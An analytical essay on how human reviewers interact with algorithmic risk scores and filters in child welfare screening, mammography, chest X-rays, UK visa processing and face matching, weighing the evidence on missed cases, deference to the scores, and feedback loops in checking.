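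This was not a randomised trial, and two of the three authors also built the tool. The overall racial gap partly returned in later years, although the improvement among high-scoring families lasted. The count of false rejections leaves out any child who suffered at home without the agency finding out. The staff who take the calls normally hear nothing about what became of a family unless a child dies or nearly dies, so they have little chance to learn which reports they were wrong to reject.

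Hotline staff can at least notice some bad scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault made the Allegheny tool display some incorrect scores. As Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise the results, staff decisions matched the scores more closely after the tool was introduced, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This is probably because they had the family's records and the caller's account in front of them. But the fault affected few reports, and most of the incorrect scores were close to the correct ones, so it was not a severe test.

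### Discussing every report

In the Colorado trial, one worker read the caller's account aloud before anyone opened the tool. This gave workers a chance to form a first impression before they saw the score, as the screeners in the Solve experiment had wanted. The team then discussed the case whatever its score. A low score could make them less worried, but it couldn't keep a report from reaching them. This is probably the most important difference from a filter like MIT Solve's 2025 tool, which failed some applications before any person saw them.

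The trial didn't test whether discussion helps, because every team in both groups discussed its cases. Grimon and Mills looked at whether larger teams benefited more, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell. The argument for discussion is that people can consider information the score leaves out. If the allegation is often decisive and isn't available to the software, rejecting reports on the score alone would discard the most useful information the agency has.

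This safeguard takes about 100 minutes of staff time per report. A team of five discusses each one for about 20 minutes on average, though a few long discussions raise that figure. The tool didn't noticeably reduce the staff time. It helped the agency make better use of investigators' visits, its scarcest resource, but did not reduce the backlog of reports to read. An employer with 34,000 applicants could not spend this much staff time on each one.

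Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another large western county, where a technical limitation let teams see the scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They estimate that access to the scores made teams about 9 percentage points less likely to investigate families in the low-risk and medium-risk bands, with no clear change for higher-risk families. The effect faded over time, even as more teams consulted the tool. Workers may have absorbed the tool's lessons or stopped taking it seriously.

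The study is weaker evidence than a trial. Once the tool was in use, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although average risk scores were the same, so the two differed in ways unrelated to seeing the score. The paper also presents a before-and-after comparison of morning and afternoon teams as its main method, then says that unreliable timestamps made such a comparison impossible. People did not discuss every case, although the paper claims at one point that they did. About a quarter of calls never reached a team, and on busy days a supervisor settled the leftover reports alone. A score would be most likely to replace discussion in these cases.

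*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County in which supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk. Little changed for children at lower risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The trial concerned investigations, so the supervisors were probably deciding what to do about families the agency had already decided to investigate.

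### Surveillance and biased records

Critics such as the political scientist Virginia Eubanks see these tools as part of a growing system of surveillance. Families who rely on public services leave more records than families who pay for help privately. Allegheny's model draws on data from courts, the jail and other county systems, so it has more information about poor families than about rich ones. Past investigations also raise a family's score, so an unfair investigation could make another more likely.

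A related objection is that the models learn from biased decisions. They predict whether an agency will remove a child, so if agencies have been too quick to remove Black children, a model can reproduce that bias. Leaving race out of the inputs, as both tools do, doesn't solve the problem, because other records can stand in for race. Such concerns led Oregon to stop using its tool and contributed to California's decision to abandon plans for one.

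The best reply comes from hospital data, which the agencies did not produce. In Colorado, children with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, across ethnic and income groups. The scores therefore reflect real danger as well as the agency's habits. It also matters how staff decide without the scores. When the Colorado teams couldn't see them, they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. Racial gaps in both counties were smaller when staff could see the scores.

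The evidence on poverty is less reassuring. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research in which, after agencies adopted such tools, investigations of poorer families rose in some counties and fell in others. The Colorado estimates suggest that the score would have increased investigations of low-income families if people had been unable to overrule it. The ability to overrule the score therefore answers the critics only as long as people use it.

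None of these studies measured the harm an investigation does to a family that did nothing wrong. Hospital records can show that a child avoided an injury, but not a parent's fear of losing a child or reluctance to ask for help afterwards. Total investigations did not rise in Colorado, so the tool probably didn't add to that harm overall. But a critic who thinks agencies already investigate too many families would want the number to fall.

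*A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) also criticizes child welfare agencies for concentrating on assessing risk at the expense of outcomes that improve children's lives. A child at high risk can gain nothing from a fourth investigation, while another at moderate risk might benefit a great deal from a first. Grimon and Mills think the Colorado teams may have been making this distinction when they passed over high-scoring children. A model that predicted the benefit of an investigation would be more useful to them, but to build it the agency would need to know what happens to similar children with and without an investigation. It could learn this by choosing at random which borderline reports to investigate, if the law allowed this and its staff accepted it.

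## Breast cancer screening: fewer readers for low-risk mammograms

Most European breast screening programmes have two radiologists independently read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In Germany, if either sees something suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist to decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. Like the team discussions in Colorado, this takes a lot of expert time, and nearly all of it goes to healthy women, since German screening finds cancer in about six women per 1,000. If software can pick out the mammograms that are almost certainly normal, a programme could give those to one reader, or to none.

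Two readers still miss some cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme found only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Counting them gives screening programmes a regular record of target cases among the people they cleared, which most employers lack.

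The number of interval cancers is only a rough measure of misses, because it includes some cancers that nobody could have seen and leaves out some that readers should have caught. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three Norwegian radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers, knowing where each tumour had turned up. The cancer was obvious in hindsight in eight cases (17%), showed faint or ambiguous signs in 19 (41%), and was not visible in the other 19. A slow-growing cancer that readers miss may cause no symptoms before the next screening round, and finding it then will look like a success for screening.

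### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI, and analysed 105,915 of them. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7% scored 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the workload figures.

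| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the MASAI trial, whose main aim was to show that this did not cause many more interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method can acceptably be, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. The limit was a 20% rise in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI passed because 18% is below 20%, but it would have failed with a limit of 15%.

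The result rules out a large harm but doesn't show a benefit. An 18% rise would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. The 12% fall (82 cancers against 93) could easily be due to chance, though ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as a finding of the trial.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer, but it is partly due to how the trial measured sensitivity, which was the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would have been 78%, so about two thirds of the gain doesn't depend on preventing interval cancers.

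The benefit of finding the other 65 or so cancers depends on what kind they were. Some would probably have turned up at the next screening, so those women benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused any harm, and treating those was unnecessary. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. They found no increase in the mildest kind of in situ cancer (cancer that has not yet invaded the surrounding tissue). That is encouraging, but the number of cancers at stage 2 or above was about the same in both groups (73 and 76). If the AI is finding dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer advanced ones in the next round of screening.

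### Sorting, marks and instructions

Besides determining how many people read each mammogram, the software showed readers its score. For scores of 8 and above, it also marked suspicious areas. Readers were told to display these marks only at the end of their reading, and to recall every woman in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence readers. They hoped that readers who knew how common cancer was in each group would dismiss doubtful findings more often at low scores and less often at high ones.

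The trial compared AI sorting and marks together against double reading without AI, so it can't separate the effect of sorting from that of the marks. Perhaps the marks helped readers find many cancers they would otherwise have missed, while single reading missed a few. To find out, researchers would need at least one more group, with two readers for every mammogram and the same scores and marks. If that group found no more cancers than the trial's AI group, the second reader was adding nothing at low scores.

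Some evidence suggests that a second reader helps. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system gave a score of 10 to 92.7% of the 949 cancers that Norwegian double reading had found. The other 69 or so would have had only one reader under the Swedish rule. So would 60% of the interval cancers in the sample, which two readers had missed.

The Swedish readers recalled only 39% of the women the software placed in the top 1%, despite the instruction, and this helped keep false alarms at the same level as in the control group.

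The saving is also less than 44% of radiologists' working time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that Norway's breast radiologists spend only about 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms, with a median of 25 seconds per reading. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would free 4.5% of their time. Each recalled woman takes about an hour, so a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would more than cancel the saving. In MASAI, recalls rose by 8%, possibly by chance. A similar rise in Norway would take up about half a working year, while replacing one reader would save nearly three. Hovda and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of AI may therefore be better detection.

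### A safety net in Germany

Germany's PRAIM study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe its software in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal, and radiologists using it saw the tag in their list of cases before they opened the images. It also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first judged these images without help. If the verdict was "normal", an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again, and the radiologist could change the verdict or keep it.

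Like Allegheny County's rule for high scores, the alert interrupts someone only when they may be about to make a false rejection, and it comes after they have formed their own opinion.

In the group read with AI, 3,959 mammograms qualified for the safety net. Readers saw an alert for 2,233 of them and changed their verdict on 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of those recalls found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group, so the alerts were a good use of the readers' time.

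Every woman had a second reader who might have flagged the same images, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far in writing that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. However, readers also rejected 1,156 alerts, and some of those women may have had cancer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists dismissed 13 cancers that an AI had correctly flagged before they read the images.

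In PRAIM, after statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, while recall rates were about the same. More than half of the increase was in situ cancer, so overdiagnosis is more of a worry here than in the Swedish trial. The comparison is also less reliable because PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and a mammogram counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it.

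### Twenty cancers and twenty-five

PRAIM is more useful for seeing what happens to mammograms that software tags as normal. The software also scored the control group's mammograms, but only radiologists using the AI viewer saw the results. We can therefore compare how readers handled normal-tagged mammograms in the two groups.

| Mammograms tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
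| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Went to a consensus discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Led to a recall | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Led to a biopsy, per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

If both groups had found cancers at the same rate, the 45 would have split about 27 to 18. If readers in the AI group had overlooked cancers because they deferred to the "normal" tag, they should also have sent fewer of these women to consensus and recalled fewer of them, but they did neither. They could still have searched less carefully for faint cancers while flagging the usual number of harmless abnormalities. The lower biopsy rate is consistent with that, but also with the group having fewer cancers to find.

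Selection is at least as plausible an explanation. Some radiologists went through the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software, which had better tools for examining suspicious images. If they also switched when a normal-tagged mammogram looked odd, more of the cancers would have ended up in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the tag and the pair of readers, but that wouldn't correct for this. Chance could also explain the gap, since it alone would produce one at least this large about 6% of the time.

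The data can't settle this, but they put an upper bound on the harm deference could have done. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36 cancers among its normal-tagged mammograms, 16 more than readers found. Those 16 would be one missed cancer per 10,000 of these mammograms, and are far fewer than the 204 cancers found after safety-net alerts. Neither group's count includes cancers that all the readers missed, which only the follow-up on interval cancers can reveal.

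Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram the AI had tagged normal, 30 seconds on one with no tag and 99 seconds on one that triggered the safety net. The fact-checkers also spent less time when the AI's confidence was high, but that experiment had a comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues could measure reading times only in the AI group, and normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway, so it is unknown how much of the difference the tag caused.

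They also calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers and spared nearly 1,900 women a recall that found nothing. With two readers each taking the average of 39 seconds, finding one of those cancers took about 170 hours of reading. At the control group's detection rate, it would have taken about 90 hours. Spending 170 hours to find one cancer is a very heavy use of reading time, and whether it is worth it depends on what else the radiologists could do with those hours.

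### When cancers are rare

It may be risky to have only one reader check mammograms that are labelled normal and rarely show cancer. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In PRAIM, readers found cancer in one in 160 mammograms overall, but in only one in 5,800 of those tagged normal.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working clinic miss more cancers because cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.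 Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

The usual explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something rare. That should also reduce false alarms, which were lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though the difference could be chance. But under the standard model of such judgments, accepting enough weaker evidence to raise false alarms from 20% to 27% would cut misses only to about 23%. The radiologists may also have searched more thoroughly in the laboratory. This is uncertain because there were only 50 cancers and the two settings differed in other ways. For example, everyone in the laboratory knew it was a study.

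*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar pattern in Sweden. Three radiologists reread 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They caught 81% of the cancers and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women, compared with 61% and 98% in the original screening. When they read the images again with an AI calibrated for ordinary screening, they caught 75% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the healthy women, which was closer to the AI's own results. The AI's advice helped them find 16 more cancers but was followed by 39 new misses.

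A reader may be right to become more reluctant to recall women from a low-risk pile. Suppose this reluctance lowers sensitivity from 70% to 50% and the false alarm rate from 2% to 1%. In 10,000 ordinary mammograms with 80 cancers, readers would miss 16 more cancers and spare about 100 women a recall. In 10,000 low-risk mammograms with three cancers, they would spare about the same number of women but miss, on average, less than one more cancer. The Swedish trial's designers hoped for this effect. It does harm if the software has put a higher-risk woman in the low-risk pile, or if readers stop looking properly instead of just requiring more evidence before a recall.

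Ordinary records would hardly show whether readers had become less careful in this way. At PRAIM's rate, a programme would need more than half a million mammograms to measure readers' sensitivity on 100 cancers from the normal-tagged pile. Evans and colleagues suggest that clinics could routinely insert known cases instead. With 100 inserted cancers, a programme could estimate the share its readers catch to within about ten percentage points. That would test the readers but not the software, because the programme would have chosen which cancers to put in the pile.

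### Ruling mammograms out altogether

The next step would be to leave low-scoring mammograms unread. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, present a method for counting the cancers this would miss. They used 114,229 mammograms from one American centre, where radiologists had read every image and 864 women received a cancer diagnosis within a year. The AI model Mirai gave each mammogram a risk score, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if radiologists had not read the mammograms that scored below a threshold.

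They define three rates, each as a share of the mammograms ruled out:

- The gross false omission rate counts every cancer among them.
- The net rate counts only the cancers that radiologists had found, since the others would have gone unnoticed anyway.
- The adjusted net rate then subtracts any extra cancers that radiologists would find among the remaining mammograms because they had fewer to read.

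At a threshold of 0.20, for example, the software rules out 85,220 mammograms. These include 223 cancers, a gross rate of 0.26%. Radiologists had missed 82 of these cancers and found the other 141, so the net rate is 0.17%. The mammograms that people still read include 66 cancers that radiologists originally missed. If radiologists now found 30% of those, or about 20, the net loss would be 121 cancers and the adjusted rate 0.14%.

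The same data show how much radiologists would have to improve for the gains to offset the losses:

| Threshold | Mammograms ruled out | Cancers ruled out that radiologists had found | Missed cancers among the rest | Share of these that radiologists must now find to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 2 | 147 | 1% |
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.09 | 53% | 65 | 104 | 63% |
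| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

If the software rules out more than about 60% of mammograms, even perfect reading of the rest could not make up for the cancers it misses. At the threshold of 0.05, which Bernstein and colleagues highlight, a 30% improvement in reading the remaining mammograms would slightly more than make up for the missed cancers.

They stress that 30% is only an illustration, and it looks optimistic. They expect an improvement partly because cancers would be more common among the remaining mammograms. But at this threshold the share with cancer rises only from 0.76% to 1.1%. Evans and colleagues thought that even a rise from 0.3% to 1% was unlikely to affect their radiologists. Any improvement would have to come mostly from the time saved or from AI marks on the images. In MASAI, where readers had both, interval cancers fell by only 12%, if they fell at all.

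The higher threshold is also a poor choice because it gives too little weight to missed cancers. Bernstein and colleagues picked 0.20 because it maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common rule known as Youden's J. With cancer this rare, the rule treats one missed cancer as no worse than 131 unnecessary readings, or about two hours of work at a minute each, which few patients would accept. In effect, it rules out every woman whose risk is below average.

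A threshold chosen from old records may also not suit new images. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, British researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 sites and had to recalibrate the threshold because the scores had shifted. A programme that had already stopped reading low-scoring mammograms could still count interval cancers after a year or two. But it could no longer calculate the net rate, because nobody would know which of those cancers a radiologist would have found. To calculate it, the programme would need radiologists to read an audit sample without seeing the scores.

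### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader of mammograms but not as a replacement for radiologists. With chest X-rays, AI already handles some images without a radiologist. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of AI that identifies normal images on its own. In the largest study under real working conditions, in Moscow, the AI handled 54.8% of 575,549 preventive X-rays without a radiologist, and costs fell by 43.7%. Across the studies, the AI recognised an average of 97.8% of abnormal images.

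The review concludes that these systems are ready for clinical use, but it formally rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Results vary widely between studies. In a Danish study, the AI caught 99.1% of abnormal images but could clear only 28% of the total, while the AI in an Indian study cleared 99.8% but missed a third of the abnormal images. Vasilev and Bazhin also worked on the Moscow study, whose results are suspiciously neat. The review's figures for it show no false alarms among the 260,058 images that the AI flagged as abnormal. They also imply that 45% of the X-rays were abnormal, although the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The study may not have judged which images were abnormal independently of the AI's sorting.

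Missed abnormalities are also harder to interpret than missed breast cancers. Some of the studies looked for dozens of conditions, and overlooking an old scar is much less serious than overlooking a tumour. A low overall error rate could therefore hide a high one for the few conditions that matter most. Counting later diagnoses would be a better test, but a programme would have to do it separately for each serious disease.

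Vasilev and colleagues propose having two AI systems examine each X-ray and letting either one pass it on to a radiologist. They estimate that this would still cut costs by 40.4% and expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors. It would eliminate them only if the two systems never missed the same serious abnormality, which is unlikely if some tumours are hard to see on an X-ray.

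## Visas and face matching: how closely officials check approved cases

From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, used software it called the streaming tool to label each visa application green, amber or red. An official still decided every application, whereas the Moscow software cleared X-rays that no radiologist saw. But the label affected how long officials spent on an application and how much of it they checked, so the main risk with green applications was false acceptance.

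### What the colours meant for officials

The Home Office processed about 2.9 million visa applications in 2015/16, more than three quarters of them for visits. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), a report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, describes how two offices handled applications. The screening tool used the answers to yes/no questions about each application, along with records of past immigration abuses. The table shows what happened to visit visa applications in Croydon in January and February 2017. The times assume a working day of seven and a half hours.

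| Label | Applications | Refused | Daily target per officer | Time per decision at that target | Decisions a manager had to check because of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 | 6 minutes | Refusals |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 | 13 minutes | None |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 | 18 minutes | Approvals |

Amber and red applications also got extra checks, such as a phone call to the applicant's employer. By 2019, Croydon had lowered its target for green applications to 54 a day, but Manila expected nearly 85, according to *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020).

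The rules on managers' checks made it easier to agree with the colour than to go against it. An officer with doubts about a green application could approve it and move on, or refuse it and justify the refusal to a manager. Officers still went against the colour about 3,600 times in those two months, mostly by approving red applications. Croydon had five managers to check these decisions, about 18 a day each, and they told inspectors they had no time to sample any others. Nobody had to check the roughly 13,000 green approvals, more than half of all decisions. Most of them got no second reading, whereas MIT Solve could tolerate some doubtful automatic passes because later judges would read those applications again.

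They would also have been hard to check later. Under the guidance, officers who approved a green application had to write down their reasons instead of keeping supporting documents. In a sample of 40 visit visas that Croydon had approved, 25 had incomplete or generic notes.

### Did the colour become the decision?

Bolt warned in 2017 that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", especially for applications rated green. A pass mark can make a reviewer less careful, and he thought officers might look for evidence that fitted the colour and overlook the rest. When inspectors disputed some decisions, managers seemed to defend them by citing the colour.

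The Home Office replied that officers had to assess every application against the immigration rules, whatever its colour rating. It also said that a new checking system, introduced in April 2017, included daily random checks that would cover approvals of green-rated applications. These checks were the right kind of safeguard, but the Croydon office struggled to staff them. A Home Office manager who examined its work in September 2018 reported that it had managed only light-touch reviews that summer.

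Officers approved nearly half of red applications, which supports the Home Office's defence for that group. In 2019 Bolt watched an officer grant two linked red applications once he was satisfied about the applicants' jobs, income and reasons for travel. Bolt was less sure that officers were assessing green applications individually. Officers in Croydon were then approving 99.5% of green visit applications from Africa, compared with 55% of red ones.

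A 99.5% approval rate doesn't show whether officers were careless. If officers catch five bad applications among 1,000 green ones, the approval rate is 99.5% whether there were five bad applications in total or 50. To tell the difference, someone would have to carefully review a random sample of green approvals with their supporting documents.

The closest thing to such a test is the sample of files that inspectors read for the 2017 report. They disputed three of 153 approvals and 27 of 256 refusals, so they found more signs of wrongful refusal than of wrongful approval. But the report does not split these results by colour, and the offices had kept too few documents in a fifth of the files for inspectors to tell whether the decision was reasonable. There is therefore much better evidence that officials checked green applications lightly than that they wrongly approved many of them.

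### How checks can create the evidence for a label

In 2020 the charity Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove challenged the tool in court, arguing in part that it discriminated by nationality. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* says people of certain nationalities automatically got a red rating. Bolt describes nationality as one of several factors in the score, along with others such as age, travel history and reason for travel.

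Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) summarises the other main argument, which concerned a feedback loop. Applicants with a "suspect" nationality got a higher risk score, so officials examined their applications more sceptically and refused more of them. The Home Office then used the high refusal rate to justify keeping that nationality on the list.

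This can happen even if every refusal is correct. Suppose officials receive 1,000 applications from each of two nationalities, and 100 in each group contain false information. The officials have time for 1,000 thorough checks. A thorough check always finds the false information, while a quick look never does.

1. The first group has a red label and gets 800 of the thorough checks. The second has a green label and gets 200.
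2. Officials find about 80 bad applications in the first group and 20 in the second.
3. The records show refusal rates of 8% and 2%, so the first group looks four times as risky.
4. Officials divide the next year's checks in proportion to refusals, and the first group gets 800 again.

The gap never closes, although the two groups are identical. Officials gain nothing from checking the groups unequally, because dividing the checks equally would catch the same 100 bad applications. If their suspicion of the first group also leads them to refuse 5% of its good applications, its refusal rate rises to 12.5% and the label looks even better supported.

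Officials could discover the mistake by calculating refusals per thorough check, which come to 10% in both groups. But this works only if they choose at random which applications to check within each group. If they start with the most suspicious ones, the group with fewer checks will tend to have more refusals per check, even when the groups are equally risky.

The loop can also affect a single applicant. Bolt's 2017 report describes a delivery driver in Israel whose employer had offered him and his family a trip to the UK. Officials refused the visa for lack of evidence, although the employer had already confirmed his account to them. They withdrew the refusal after inspectors objected, but by then he had missed the trip. The employer would no longer pay for one, so officials refused him again. Previous refusals were among the standard inputs to the tool, so one bad refusal could make the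 next application look riskier.

It is unclear how strong the loop was in practice. The tool also used records of people who broke their visa conditions after arriving, and these records depend less on how closely an official read the application. However, the Home Office could record such breaches only for people it had let in.

According to Computer Weekly, the department said in its defence that the data indicated whether an application might need more or less scrutiny. This is a good reason to sort applications if the groups really differ. If 20% of the first group's applications were bad and 5% of the second's, giving the first group 800 of 1,000 checks would catch 170 bad applications, compared with 125 if officials divided the checks equally. But officials who relied on raw refusal rates would check the groups unequally whether or not the groups really differed.

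HuffPost UK reported that the Home Office suspended the tool on 7 August 2020, before the case was heard, but rejected the claim of racial discrimination. No court therefore ruled on the feedback loop.

### The tool that replaced it

Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* quotes a letter in which the government promised a redesign by 30 October 2020. The Home Office still described the replacement as interim in January 2023, when inspectors visited for *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023).

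At first, staff sorted visit applications by four criteria: recent travel or residence in the UK or certain other European countries, two years of steady work, a trip costing no more than 10% of annual income, and a planned stay of less than a month. Applications that met at least three went to junior officials as "non-complex", and the rest went to more senior ones as "complex". The Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination in October 2021 and partly automated the sorting a month later, naming the new system the Complexity Application Routing Solution.

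A minister has to authorise the list. A nationality can qualify because many of its citizens claim asylum in the UK or because officials refuse many of its applications on grounds of deception. The second criterion could sustain a feedback loop, since officials find more deception where they check more documents. In one week, extra checks at Croydon turned up 80 to 100 forgeries.

The policy required extra checks on applications that matched a certain risk profile before anyone decided them. One manager told inspectors that this was too much work, so officers decided first and sent an application for checks only if they wanted to approve it. This may efficiently prevent false acceptances, but it could make the problem worse, because when an officer's suspicion is mistaken, the refusal enters the records without the check that might have corrected it.

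The new system has a better safeguard for approvals. Managers are supposed to review 10% of decisions in both streams every day, including those that agree with the label, though inspectors found that they did fewer reviews when they had many new staff to train. Junior officials can also pass an application up to a more senior colleague if it looks complex. They did this with 529 (about 15%) of the 3,620 applications that arrived on one day in November 2022 and were classed by the tool as non-complex. They had some reason not to, because the applications they handed over didn't count towards their target of 40 to 50 decisions a day.

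Neal concluded that officials were generally deciding applications on their merits. Inspectors sampled 100 files and saw no sign in 81 of them that the label had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written that they took the label into account. Staff said this was standard wording. Files are weak evidence of how closely officers check, because an officer who barely reads an application can leave the same notes as one who reads it closely. But staff seem to have thought the new labels mattered less than the old ones. One manager said that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue".

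### Why a better filter leaves harder errors

Even a reviewer who ignores the software's verdict can catch a smaller share of errors when the software improves. Suppose 100 people apply with forged documents, 90 of them crude and 10 skilful. A reviewer working alone catches 95% of the crude forgeries and half of the skilful ones, missing nine or ten in all.

If software first stops 90% of the crude forgeries and 20% of the skilful ones, the reviewer sees the remaining nine crude and eight skilful forgeries and misses four or five. The reviewer is as careful and skilled as before but now catches 74% of the forgeries they see, down from about 90%. Even so, only half as many forgeries get through. The combination would do worse than the reviewer alone only if the reviewer missed more than 56% of the remaining forgeries, which could happen if officials treated a pass from the software as the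 decision.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* tested this with face recognition software, which scores the similarity of two photographs and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers used four commercial algorithms to compare photographs of about 2,090 people with one another, for a total of nearly nine million comparisons. They then selected pairs of different people that the software would wrongly match at lower thresholds but not at higher ones, and sorted them into three levels of difficulty.

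The 801 reviewers were volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of different people (three from each band) and three of the same person. They did not know what the software had decided, so deference to it can't explain the results. They mistook different people for the same person 8.5% of the time in the easiest band, about 10% in the middle one and 21% in the hardest. The share of errors they missed therefore more than doubled, but detection fell from 91.5% to 79%, not by more than half as stated in the paper's discussion.

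The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors would remain after human review, though the paper does not include one. The table covers a million comparisons between different people, about as many as a single police search would make in a database of a million faces.

| Software's false match rate | False matches by the software | Caught by reviewers | Missed by reviewers | Share missed |
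|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 912 | 88 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 89 | 11 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 21% |

The strictest setting leaves about a fortieth as many false matches as the loosest, even though reviewers miss more than twice the share of them. The exact numbers are uncertain. The study used the most similar pairs in each band, so reviewers might do better on typical pairs. But they might do worse in practice, because all the study's photographs were of high quality, and real reviewers usually know that the software has declared a match, which could make them less critical.

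Stricter settings also affect whether human review is worthwhile. The reviewers failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches, perhaps partly because most of the pairs in the test showed different people. If experienced staff wrongly rejected only 1% of 10,000 genuine matches, they would reject 100 at either the loosest or the strictest setting. They would catch 912 false matches at the loosest setting but only eight at the strictest. Review at the strictest setting may still be worthwhile if a false match could lead to an arrest, but probably not if it would only let someone use a colleague's gym pass.

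Some algorithms may make errors that are easier for people to spot than others. In the hardest band, reviewers missed about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from a fourth, although the four algorithms had similar error rates. An organisation that relies on human review could reasonably prefer an algorithm whose mistakes its staff can spot. But each of these percentages comes from only three pairs of faces, so the organisation should test many more pairs before choosing an algorithm on that basis.

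## Academic journals: what to do with papers no referee can reach

Visa officials still had to open every application, however briefly. Academic journals send papers to volunteer experts, called referees, and some journals now receive more papers than their referees can take. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter from a journal that declined to review a paper because it was receiving more submissions than it could review. Turner doesn't name the journal, and one letter can't show how common such rejections are.

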